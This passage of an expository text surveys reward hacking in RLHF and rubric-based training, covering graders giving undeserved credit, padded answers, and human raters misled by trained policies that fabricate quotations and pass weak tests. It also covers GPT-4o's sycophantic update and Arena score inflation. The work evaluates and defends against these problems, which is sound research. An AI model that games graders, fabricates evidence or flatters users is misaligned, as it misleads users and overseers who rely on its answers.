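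*Reading samples* let Liu and colleagues discover the deception that two judges had missed. If an exploit appears in 3% of answers, a random sample of 100 has a 95% chance of including at least one example. At 1%, the chance is 63%. Reading the highest-scoring answers as well makes the reader more likely to see an exploit that raises scores.

Reading a policy's answers works best for finding obvious exploits. If a policy makes every answer slightly longer or more confident, no single answer may look wrong, and the reader may also prefer answers like these. Counting features of the answers can reveal changes that are too gradual to notice by reading. Eisenstein and colleagues compared the frequency of lists, the length of answers and the share of numbers in summaries before and after training. Such counts show that the policy has changed, but people still have to judge whether the change improved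 its answers.

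## Verdicts on a rubric and verdicts on the whole answer

Some developers train without a reward model. For each prompt they use a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria, and a language model, the grader, decides which criteria an answer meets. If $g_k$ is 1 when the grader credits criterion $k$ and 0 when it doesn't, and $w_k$ is the criterion's weight, the reward is

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, g_k}{\sum_k w_k}.$$

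This reward can fail because the grader misapplies a criterion or because the rubric omits something important. Suppose a criterion for a question about chest pain requires the answer to recommend a heart test and explain why. If an answer recommends the test without a reason and still gets credit, the grader has made a mistake. If another answer meets every criterion but also suggests a dangerous dose of aspirin, which no criterion mentions, even a grader that applies the rubric correctly will give it full marks.

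*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), a Scale AI study, tested separately for grading errors and for omissions in the rubrics. Stronger models applied the same rubrics to the same answers to find grading errors, then compared answers with and without the rubric to find omissions.

### Credits that the panel rejects

The training runs applied GRPO to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using 12,519 medical and 19,806 science prompts. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a dataset of criteria generated by language models. In each field, one run used a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 also graded the answers, but its verdicts did not count toward the reward. On the starting model's answers, the weak grader agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria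 and 76% of science criteria. The strong grader agreed on 92% in both fields.

The *exploitation rate* measures how much of what the policy has just learned to get credit for is undeserved. Let $N_k$ be 1 if the training grader credits criterion $k$ at this checkpoint but didn't at the previous one, 25 training steps earlier. Let $J_k$ be 1 if all three panel models reject it. Summing over every criterion of every test prompt,

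$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, N_k\, J_k}{\sum_k w_k\, N_k}.$$

Suppose the newly credited criteria have weights 5, 3 and 2. If the whole panel rejects the criterion with weight 3, the rate is 30%. If even one panel model accepts it, the rate is zero, so Mahmoud and colleagues treat their figures as lower bounds.

| Field | Weak grader | Strong grader |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
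| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The rise is more informative than the level, because GPT-4o-mini's error rates on the starting model's answers imply that roughly a third of its medical credits were already wrong before training. Random grading errors may also explain part of the rise, since they make up a larger share of a policy's new credits once it stops improving. But the weak grader's reward kept climbing to the end of training, while the panel's score for the same medical answers levelled off around step 250. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed about the same rise in medicine.

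Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 diagnose 53,447 undeserved credits. In 36% of cases, the grader had given credit when the answer met only part of a criterion with several requirements. In 35% it had inferred something the answer didn't state or support, and in 29% it had accepted a related idea in place of the required one. The strong grader made about a seventh as many of these errors, in almost the same proportions. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a cruder exploit, in which answers increasingly included claims of satisfying the rubric even when they lacked the required derivation or explanation.

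Because panel verdicts are expensive, Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a signal that can be computed without a grader. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, let it write answers, and compute how much less probable those answers become when the rubric is removed. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to meet the rubric's criteria without seeing them. The signal tracked the panel's rubric score closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97 within each run, and in the four main runs it peaked within 100 steps of that score. A developer could use it to choose a checkpoint without any preference verdicts, but it measures progress towards the rubric and so can't detect problems the rubric doesn't cover.

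### The same judges without the rubric

For the second test, the panel compared the final policy from the strong-grader medical run with the starting model on 500 prompts. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but the same three models preferred the starting model on 78.4% when they judged without it. Neither verdict was a tie on 432 prompts. On 304 of these, the panel chose the trained policy with the rubric and the starting model without it, and on only eight did it do the reverse.

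The rubric-free judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on five dimensions and overall.

| Dimension | Starting model | Trained policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The overall rating fell less with the strong grader, by 0.95 points in medicine and 0.31 in science, compared with 2.26 and 1.65 with the weak one. The strong grader would therefore look like a successful defence if its policy were compared with one trained with the weak grader, but not if it were compared with the starting model. Its highest win rate against the starting model was 37.6%, in science.

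### Why the rubric may favour worse answers

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics reward adding material much more than they penalize adding the wrong material. They had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from the medical rubrics. Criteria that reward an answer for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style feature, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria against errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. It is much easier to list facts that a good answer should contain than to list every way it could mislead.

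During training, the share of inclusion criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of criteria against errors and unwanted content that they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Under the rubric's weights, the gain on inclusion criteria added 13.4 points of reward out of 100, whereas failing every criterion of the second kind would have lowered the reward by only 4.4 points relative to the starting model. Answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, and the share of disclaimer criteria they met rose from 26% to 60%.

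The evidence for this cause is correlational, as Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge. When they compared answers to the same prompt at different checkpoints, answers that met more inclusion criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more incorrect claims (0.20). The correlation with the *share* of claims that were incorrect was close to zero, so the extra errors seem to come from making more claims.

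They also tested the trained policy on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with physician-written rubrics that put 22.5% of their weight on avoiding errors and unwanted content. The overall rating fell by only 0.24 there. They connect the smaller effects to the more balanced rubrics, but this can't explain the ratings, because those rubrics weren't used to train the policy and the rubric-free judges never saw them. A more likely reason is that answers to these prompts grew 1.7-fold instead of 2.8-fold.

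Changing the reward and training again gives stronger evidence. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, used the same starting model and medical dataset but added a measure of precision. They split an answer into units of about a sentence and compute the share $P$ that are both factually correct and necessary for meeting the criteria. With $C$ for the ordinary rubric reward, the new reward is

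$$\frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P\,C}{\beta^2 P + C}.$$

Suppose padding raises $C$ from 0.5 to 0.6 but lowers $P$ from 0.5 to 0.25. With $\beta = 1$, the reward falls from 0.50 to 0.35. In experiments by Ryu and colleagues, the policy's win rate against the starting model was 10.6% with the ordinary reward and 68.0% with the new one, at similar rubric coverage. GPT-5.4 judged these comparisons using the Scale AI prompt, so it was told to look for conciseness and factual correctness, which the new reward targeted. They report that the policy also beat the starting model under other judge prompts.

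*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes part of the problem to the weighted sum, in which easy points elsewhere can make up for a missed decision. Deleting the most important recommendation from a medical answer lowered the reward by only 0.9 points, while naming an extra item without analysing it added 7.3. After training on such a reward, Qwen3-4B's score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on HealthBench's ordinary criteria but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on a separate set of physician-written criteria.

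The researchers then grouped the same criteria and gave credit for a group only when an answer met every criterion in it. This recovered a third of the loss, while shortening the answers by 42% recovered almost none. So neither the rubric's omissions nor the length of the answers can fully explain the loss.

### Which verdict deserves more trust

One reason to prefer the rubric-free verdict is that the policy was not trained on it, so training magnifies the verdict's errors only where the rubric has the same flaw.

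Another reason to favour the rubric verdict is that Mahmoud and colleagues checked it against pass-or-fail labels from medical and science experts, about 3,200 per field. The panel models scored between 79 and 81 out of 100 on macro-F1, a measure that weights passes and fails equally, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. The graded answers came from older GPT-4 models, so the check doesn't show how well the panel grades answers from a policy trained on rubrics. The study reports no human check of the rubric-free verdicts.

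The rubric-free verdict isn't neutral either, because parts of the judges' prompt work against long answers. Two of its five dimensions, conciseness and relevance, count against padding. The scale for factual correctness depends on the number of errors (five or more earn the lowest rating), so an answer three times as long with the same error rate scores worse. The prompt ends by instructing judges to score an answer that lists many items and gets several wrong below a shorter, accurate one. That is a defensible view of medical advice, but the answer it penalises is much like what the trained policy produces. Without that instruction, the margin might have been smaller.

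Judges without a rubric can also contradict each other. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two such judges compared policies trained on rubrics with the untrained model, across three training seeds.

| Field | Untrained model preferred, DeepSeek-V4-Pro (%) | Untrained model preferred, GPT-5.6-luna (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7 | 93.6 |
| Science | 1.2 | 90.3 |
| Dialogue | 24.3 | 44.9 |
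| Writing | 0.0 | 1.4 |

In science, training on rubrics looks like a success or a serious failure depending on the judge. In medicine, both judges prefer the untrained model, which also does better on the physician-written criteria, although a model graded those too. The evidence that medical answers got worse is therefore fairly good, but the size of the decline is uncertain.

Mahmoud and colleagues name two main limits of their study. All the reference verdicts come from models, and even a panel of models from three companies can err together because capable models share many mistakes. They also trained each configuration only once. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used three seeds with a different policy and grader, which makes it unlikely that the medical reversal was a chance result of a single run.

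### Rubric Dropout and an outside score

*Rubric Dropout*, published in August 2026 by another team with members at Scale AI, tests a defence that leaves the criteria unchanged but omits a random share of them from the reward at each training step. A trick that satisfies one criterion is therefore not rewarded every time. Within a step, all answers to a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, which keeps their rewards comparable.

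To measure the benefit, the researchers wanted a measure of quality that did not depend on the training grader or the training rubrics. Every 20 steps, the policy answered prompts from HealthBench-Hard or ResearchQA, two benchmarks with their own rubrics. Both GPT-4o-mini, the training grader, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the answers. Claude is a stronger model from another company and costs 20 times as much to run. The table gives Claude's scores for the 8-billion-parameter policy, with and without dropping half the criteria. The late averages cover steps 400 to 600.

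| Benchmark | Peak, no defence | Peak, dropout | Late average, no defence | Late average, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Hard | 31.2 | 31.5 | 28.2 | 30.1 |
| ResearchQA | 67.5 | 69.8 | 50.4 | 57.4 |

Dropout helps mostly by reducing the decline after the peak. On both benchmarks, the undefended run's peak is higher than the average with dropout late in training.

The medical gains are also small compared with the variation between runs. The team repeated ordinary dropout only for the 4-billion-parameter medical policy, where the two runs had late averages of 26.2 and 23.1, compared with 23.2 for the undefended policy. The paper's headline gain of three points on HealthBench-Hard comes from the first run, and the second shows no gain. The seven-point gain on ResearchQA is harder to attribute to chance, but it also comes from only one run with the defence and one without.

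The researchers argue that a fixed bias in Claude could shift its scores but couldn't make them fall while GPT-4o-mini's rise. This is correct for a constant bias, but a grader that marks down long answers would penalise answers more as they got longer. The researchers acknowledge that their test can't rule out errors that change with the policy.

The outside score is independent of the training criteria, so it can show that a policy has fooled its grader or learned tricks that work only on the training rubrics. But it is still a rubric score, so it may miss faults that rubrics in general do not penalise. In the Scale AI study, the trained policy's HealthBench score rose from 0.21 to 0.31, while judges without a rubric rated its answers to the same benchmark slightly worse overall. Comparing whole answers from the dropout and undefended policies would show whether this defence has the same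 problem.

### A grader with a known bias

With real graders, researchers have to infer which bias a policy is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a test bed called CHERRL in which they choose the bias themselves. One judge scores the answer against the rubric. Another checks for a chosen feature, such as praise of the answer's own quality, and adds a bonus when it finds one:

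$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + \alpha\, b, \qquad b \in \{0, 1\}.$$

The policy trains on the biased score, with $\alpha = 0.5$ in the main experiments. The researchers record the clean score separately, so they can see when the two diverge. They date the start of hacking to the step at which two measures have both passed set thresholds: the gap between the scores, and how often the feature appears among high-scoring answers.

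Qwen3-4B was trained with each of four biases on two datasets, one for instruction following and one for health. Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs, starting anywhere from step 68 to step 478. It started sooner when the feature the bias rewarded already tended to occur in good answers. Self-praise did not tend to occur in good answers, and hacking through it took 460 steps to appear on the health data and 478 on the instruction-following data. A shorter experiment would have missed it, and a defence against self-praise would have seemed unnecessary.

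The test bed also shows that comparing whole answers can miss damage. After instruction-following training without an injected bias, the policy scored 33.3 on IFBench, which tests whether answers obey instructions, and 8.5 on Arena-Hard, where a judge compares whole answers. The policy that had learned self-praise scored 23.7 on IFBench but 10.5 on Arena-Hard. Wang and colleagues suggest that the Arena-Hard judge may favour some of the patterns this policy learned. The Arena-Hard scores are low and close together, so the two-point lead may be noise, but Arena-Hard clearly failed to detect a loss of almost ten points on the skill that the training was meant to improve.

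A developer could use such a test bed to check whether a defence stops a particular exploit and whether the chosen evaluator detects it. The clean score has the same weakness as a gold model's score when used as a measure of general quality. It comes from Qwen3.5-27B, so a policy could get a high clean score by exploiting that model's own biases, even if the defence blocks the injected bias.

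## Human votes and where people are misled

Gold scores, clean scores and judges' verdicts all come from models, so none of them shows whether people would agree. New human comparisons of the trained policies' answers test this directly. They include the unusual answers that optimization produces, and a model judge's errors can't affect the result.

People also don't share every bias of the reward models trained on their choices. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) had people make small edits that improved summaries. When an edit also shortened the summary, other people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model preferred it only 62.6% of the time. Human voters could therefore have credited a defence for correcting this bias towards longer summaries, while a second reward model trained on the same labels might not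 have.

A vote records only what certain people preferred under certain conditions. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, describes Chatbot Arena's voters as a community of model enthusiasts who write their own prompts. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that models may overfit to the formats and subjects popular there. More votes from the same community would narrow the confidence interval without making the voters any more like other users. Votes also depend on how long voters look at the responses and whether they can check what they read.

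### The first human over-optimization curve

Two years before Gao and colleagues' simulation, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI measured over-optimization with human votes. They used RLHF to train language models to summarize Reddit posts. To see how far a policy could raise the reward before the reward stopped being useful, they trained several policies with PPO against an early version of the reward model, varying the KL penalty. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with those written by the original posters.

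Optimizing a little against the reward model improved the summaries. With more optimization, people preferred them much less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with human preferences. One over-optimized policy had a KL divergence of 250 from its starting point, compared with 14 to 18 for the project's final policies. Its summary of a complaint about a broken fridge began "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair", and it used nearly the same misspelled template for posts about gymnastics, work passwords and old scars.

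The experiment shows that the rise and fall also occurs with real human preferences. The labellers caught the exploit, but under good conditions, since the defects were obvious and they could read the whole post. Exploits that fool the reward model but not people are the easy case for human evaluation.

### Three minutes to check an answer

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for exploits that fool people too. (The first author is not the Wen of *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*.) They chose two tasks with known correct answers. In one, a policy answered questions on passages of about 5,000 tokens from the QuALITY dataset, picking one of two options and arguing for it. In the other, it wrote programs to solve problems from the APPS benchmark.

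The question-answering policies were trained with PPO against one of two reward models, one based on Chatbot Arena votes and the other on people's judgements of similar arguments. For programming, there were too few human judgements to train a reward model. In a pilot study, evaluators typically checked a program with two or three simple tests, so the reward was 1 if a program passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This reward correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, almost as well as human verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

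The researchers then recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students with Python experience. The readers had three minutes to decide whether an answer was right, with the passage in front of them. The students had ten minutes and could run the code on their own tests. Each group judged answers to 250 questions without knowing whether each answer came from a policy before or after training.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval (points) | Verdicts that were wrong, before and after (%) | Wrong answers accepted, before and after (%) |
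|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8, 48.2 | 46.7, 70.2 |
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 | 42.9, 58.5 | 41.0, 65.1 |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3, 45.7 | 29.6, 47.9 |

The last column covers only questions that both policies got wrong. Approval rose even though correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. With the task-specific reward, readers' verdicts on the trained policy's answers were less accurate than coin tosses.

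*The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper on unstable training, gives the change in correctness for the first row as −1.8 points. That is enough to work out where the extra approval came from. Let $a$ be the share of answers that people approve, $e$ the share they misjudge and $c$ the share that are correct. A misjudged answer is either wrong and approved or correct and rejected, so the share of all answers that are wrong and approved is

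$$\frac{a + e - c}{2}.$$

Its change is (9.4 + 7.4 + 1.8)/2 = 9.3 points. Nearly the whole gain in approval therefore came from wrong answers.

The evaluators were no less careful with the trained policy. Readers used the full three minutes for both policies, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained policy's code (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for it. Still, between 71% and 90% of the evaluators, depending on the setting, made more errors when judging the trained policy. The programming result is the least secure, because it rests on ten people and a p-value of 0.049.

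Wen and colleagues compared the two policies' answers. Both policies invented evidence, but the starting policy's inventions were sometimes irrelevant, and it could switch from defending one option to defending the other. The trained policy argued consistently and fabricated quotations and statistics that evaluators found convincing. Its incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, yet they could pass all the tests that evaluators wrote. In one case, a program that did so passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, while the starting policy's program passed 58.3% but failed the first test an evaluator tried.

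A defence that stopped the policy from fabricating quotations would probably have lost approval with these readers. Spot checks by the developers might not reveal the problem either, because the same arguments can mislead them.

### How natural was the training?

*The Policy Cliff* and other papers cite this experiment as a case of ordinary RLHF producing misleading answers. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute this. They had planned to build on the experiment, but noticed that their copies of the trained policy each gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

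They traced this to the training code, which cut each story to a few hundred tokens before passing it to the policy. GPT-4o rated about 86% to 88% of the shortened stories as lacking enough information to answer the question. The reward models received none of the story. Under these conditions, training can't teach the policy to answer correctly and can only make its answers sound more correct.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the Arena-based reward, but gave both the policy and the reward model the full story, let the policy reason before answering, and replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original setup it had gone from about 52% to about 50%. When they shortened the policy's story and withheld it from the reward model again, but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the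 improvement came from access to the story.

Chandna and colleagues conclude that reward hacking had already disappeared in that last run, because they count it as hacking only if accuracy falls while the reward rises. But one would also expect the reward to rise and accuracy to stay flat if the policy were becoming more persuasive without becoming more correct. They did not repeat the human study, and only human evaluators could tell whether this had happened. They also did not retrain the programming policy. They found that the code cut off about a third of the programming prompts, but would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result.

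*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply in which the original researchers defend their setup. They point out that common training software truncates text and that many companies can't afford to train on long contexts. They withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long article. But the published paper mentioned neither choice and presented the training as standard practice.

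The critique seriously weakens the claim that standard RLHF makes models misleading, at least for question answering, but it doesn't invalidate the human measurements. People with the full passage and three minutes accepted far more of the policy's wrong answers after training than before, however that training was done. This would have looked like progress if approval rate were the only measure.

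Both sides accept that optimizing for human feedback can reward models for misleading people. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives conditions under which a bias in preference data carries over into the reward and then into the model's behaviour. Chandna and colleagues add that misleading behaviour has already occurred in products trained on feedback from users rather than hired annotators.

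### The GPT-4o update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's tests.

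The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also changed memory and training data. Each change looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user ratings can favour agreeable answers.

Before release, OpenAI compared the new model with the old one on a small group of users, looking at thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. These results and most of the automated evaluations were favourable. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy directly. OpenAI released the update because users had liked it, and later said that releasing it was the wrong decision.

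The reward and the test shared a flaw because both relied on the same kind of human evidence, a user's reaction to an answer just after reading it. In an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

OpenAI published no win rates and no experiment that separates the effect of the ratings from the other changes, so its account of the cause remains an informed guess. It is clearer that favourable human comparisons outweighed the experts' doubts, and that within two days of the full release the company could see the model was not behaving as intended. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches over behavioural problems even when user tests look good.

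### The Llama 4 entry on Chatbot Arena

In the same month, Meta announced its open model Llama 4 Maverick with a score of 1417 on LMArena, as Chatbot Arena was then called. Meta attributed the score to an "experimental chat version", so voters had judged a different model from the one developers could download.

LMArena wrote in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena published more than 2,000 of the entry's comparisons and changed its own policies. The experimental model's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The downloadable version ranked 32nd when LMArena added it, according to a user's post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain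 Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

Heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that Meta had labelled the entry as experimental and that the site did not specifically forbid customized versions. The voters did prefer the experimental model's answers, but their votes couldn't support a claim about a model they hadn't seen. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent survey of the models, classes the score as a marketing claim and keeps it separate from the benchmark results. A test of a defence can go wrong in the same way if the developer changes the system prompt, the sampling settings or the checkpoint after people have voted.

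### What private testing can add to a score

Later in April 2025, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) raised a broader objection to Arena scores. A few companies could test many private variants of a model there and publish only the best result. One company had tested 27 variants. In a simulation, choosing the best of ten variants raised the published score by about 100 points.

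Arena's *Our response* disputes both the size of this effect and the suggestion of favouritism. Arena points out that the simulation's result depends on the spread of the variants' scores, which the researchers chose arbitrarily. Arena itself estimates a boost of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive. It also says that any company may test variants if there is capacity, under a policy it published in March 2024.

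Voting noise can explain Arena's figure but not a 100-point gain. Against evenly matched opponents, a score based on 3,000 votes has a standard error of about 6 points, so the luckiest of 50 identical models would score about 14 points too high, close to Arena's figure. Gaining 100 points by picking the best of ten variants would require their scores to have a standard deviation of about 65 points, far more than voting noise produces. Voters would have to prefer some variants to others, and new votes wouldn't remove that advantage.

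Arena counts such a gain as a real improvement and thinks it is useful to help companies find their best models. But choosing among variants by their votes is best-of-$n$ sampling applied to whole models, with voters in place of the reward model. It selects for helpfulness and for anything that misleads voters. Whether the selected variant is better depends on the quality of the votes, which neither estimate measures.

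Arena announced that if more than ten models had been in private testing at once, it would mark scores as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had come in. This addresses lucky scores but not variants tuned to voters' tastes. Style control adjusts for length and formatting, two of the traits that stood out in Llama 4's answers, but it can't adjust for a false claim that the voter didn't notice. The dispute remains open. *The Leaderboard Illusion* still claims, in its abstract for the 2025 NeurIPS conference, that selective disclosure biases Arena's scores.

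### Better conditions for judging

*Expert raters* help most when they know what to look for. OpenAI's experienced testers sensed a problem that ordinary users had missed, although they described it as a matter of tone and style. Stiennon and colleagues trained their labellers with detailed instructions, feedback and a shared chat room, because earlier labellers had liked summaries that the researchers considered poor. The trained labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other (73%). But the programmers in Wen and colleagues' study were misled despite their expertise, and the two experts who checked BNRM disagreed even about what counted as a tie.

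Collecting several votes per comparison averages out individual mistakes. Taking the majority of three labels raised agreement with the researchers in Stiennon et al. from 72% to 77%. When those researchers discussed comparisons with each other, they agreed about 95% of the time, compared with 65% to 80% without discussion. But higher agreement doesn't necessarily mean higher accuracy, because people can also be persuaded by a colleague who is wrong.

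*More time* addresses the most obvious weakness of the three-minute test. Reading a 5,000-token passage takes about 15 minutes at an ordinary speed, so the readers could only search it for support. The correct answers in QuALITY came from groups of three to five people who had no time limit, which suggests that people can answer the questions. However, judging 250 questions for two policies takes at least 125 hours if evaluators read every passage, compared with 25 hours at three minutes each.

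A developer can collect quick votes on every prompt and careful votes on only a random sample of them. The developer can then use the average difference between the two on that sample to correct the win rate from quick votes, just as human labels are used to correct a judge's win rate.

*Fact-checking aids* include tools that break an answer into parts, generate tests, write critiques or stage a debate between models. Wen and colleagues note that most studies have not tested these tools on subtle, misleading errors. The programmers in their study could already run the code, but this helped less than one might expect because the policy had learned to pass simple tests. APPS has 34 tests per problem on average, so an aid that suggested unusual inputs might have exposed more faulty programs.

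Stiennon and colleagues used an aid that required fewer resources. They had labellers write down what each summary seemed to mean before seeing the original post, which revealed ambiguities the labellers might have missed after reading it.

*Reference answers* are limited for human judges in the same way as for model judges, because on open tasks a reference is just another attempt. Labellers preferred a small trained policy's summaries to the human-written references 61% of the time, so marking summaries down whenever they differed from the reference would have penalized many improvements.

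*Delayed ratings* record whether people later found an answer useful. They suit advice whose consequences appear later, and they might have caught some of GPT-4o's flattery. However, they are slow to collect, and people who had a bad experience may not return to give one. *RLHS* (2025) proposes simulating the hindsight instead of waiting for it, but the quality of the rating then depends on how accurate the simulation is.

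### Choices and considered preferences

These remedies make sense only if a careful verdict is better than a quick one. Some people reject that assumption and treat *revealed preference*, the preference that people's choices show, as the standard. Votes can be observed, whereas what someone would want on reflection is hypothetical, and in practice somebody else has to estimate it. When OpenAI's experts overrule its users, they rely partly on the Model Spec, which OpenAI wrote. Arena's view that a large rise in score must reflect a better model fits this position, since it implies that voters can't be wrong about quality.

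The opposing view is that votes are evidence of what people want and, like any other evidence, can mislead. OpenAI took this view after withdrawing the update, writing that "it's ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly". Stiennon and colleagues likewise defined a good summary by their own judgement and hired labellers to approximate that judgement. They add that this approach would often be inappropriate for tasks where people disagree about the right behaviour, and that members of the affected groups should help to define that behaviour.

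Much of the disagreement is about whether voters would change their votes if they knew what they had missed. The readers in Wen and colleagues' study earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one, so approving a wrong answer was a mistake by their own standard. If voters like emoticons and still like them after a second look, a developer that discounts their votes is replacing their taste with its own. Flattery is harder to classify, because a user may recognize it and still enjoy it, yet make worse decisions as a result.

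A developer can test how much this matters for a particular defence by asking voters to compare the same pairs of answers again, either with a fact-check attached or after a week of using the advice. If as many votes move towards the defended policy as away from it, the win rate from the quick votes doesn't change. If most move one way, the quick votes were measuring something the voters themselves don't endorse. The fact-checkers shouldn't know which policy wrote which answer, because the voters' second choice also depends on who supplies the extra information.
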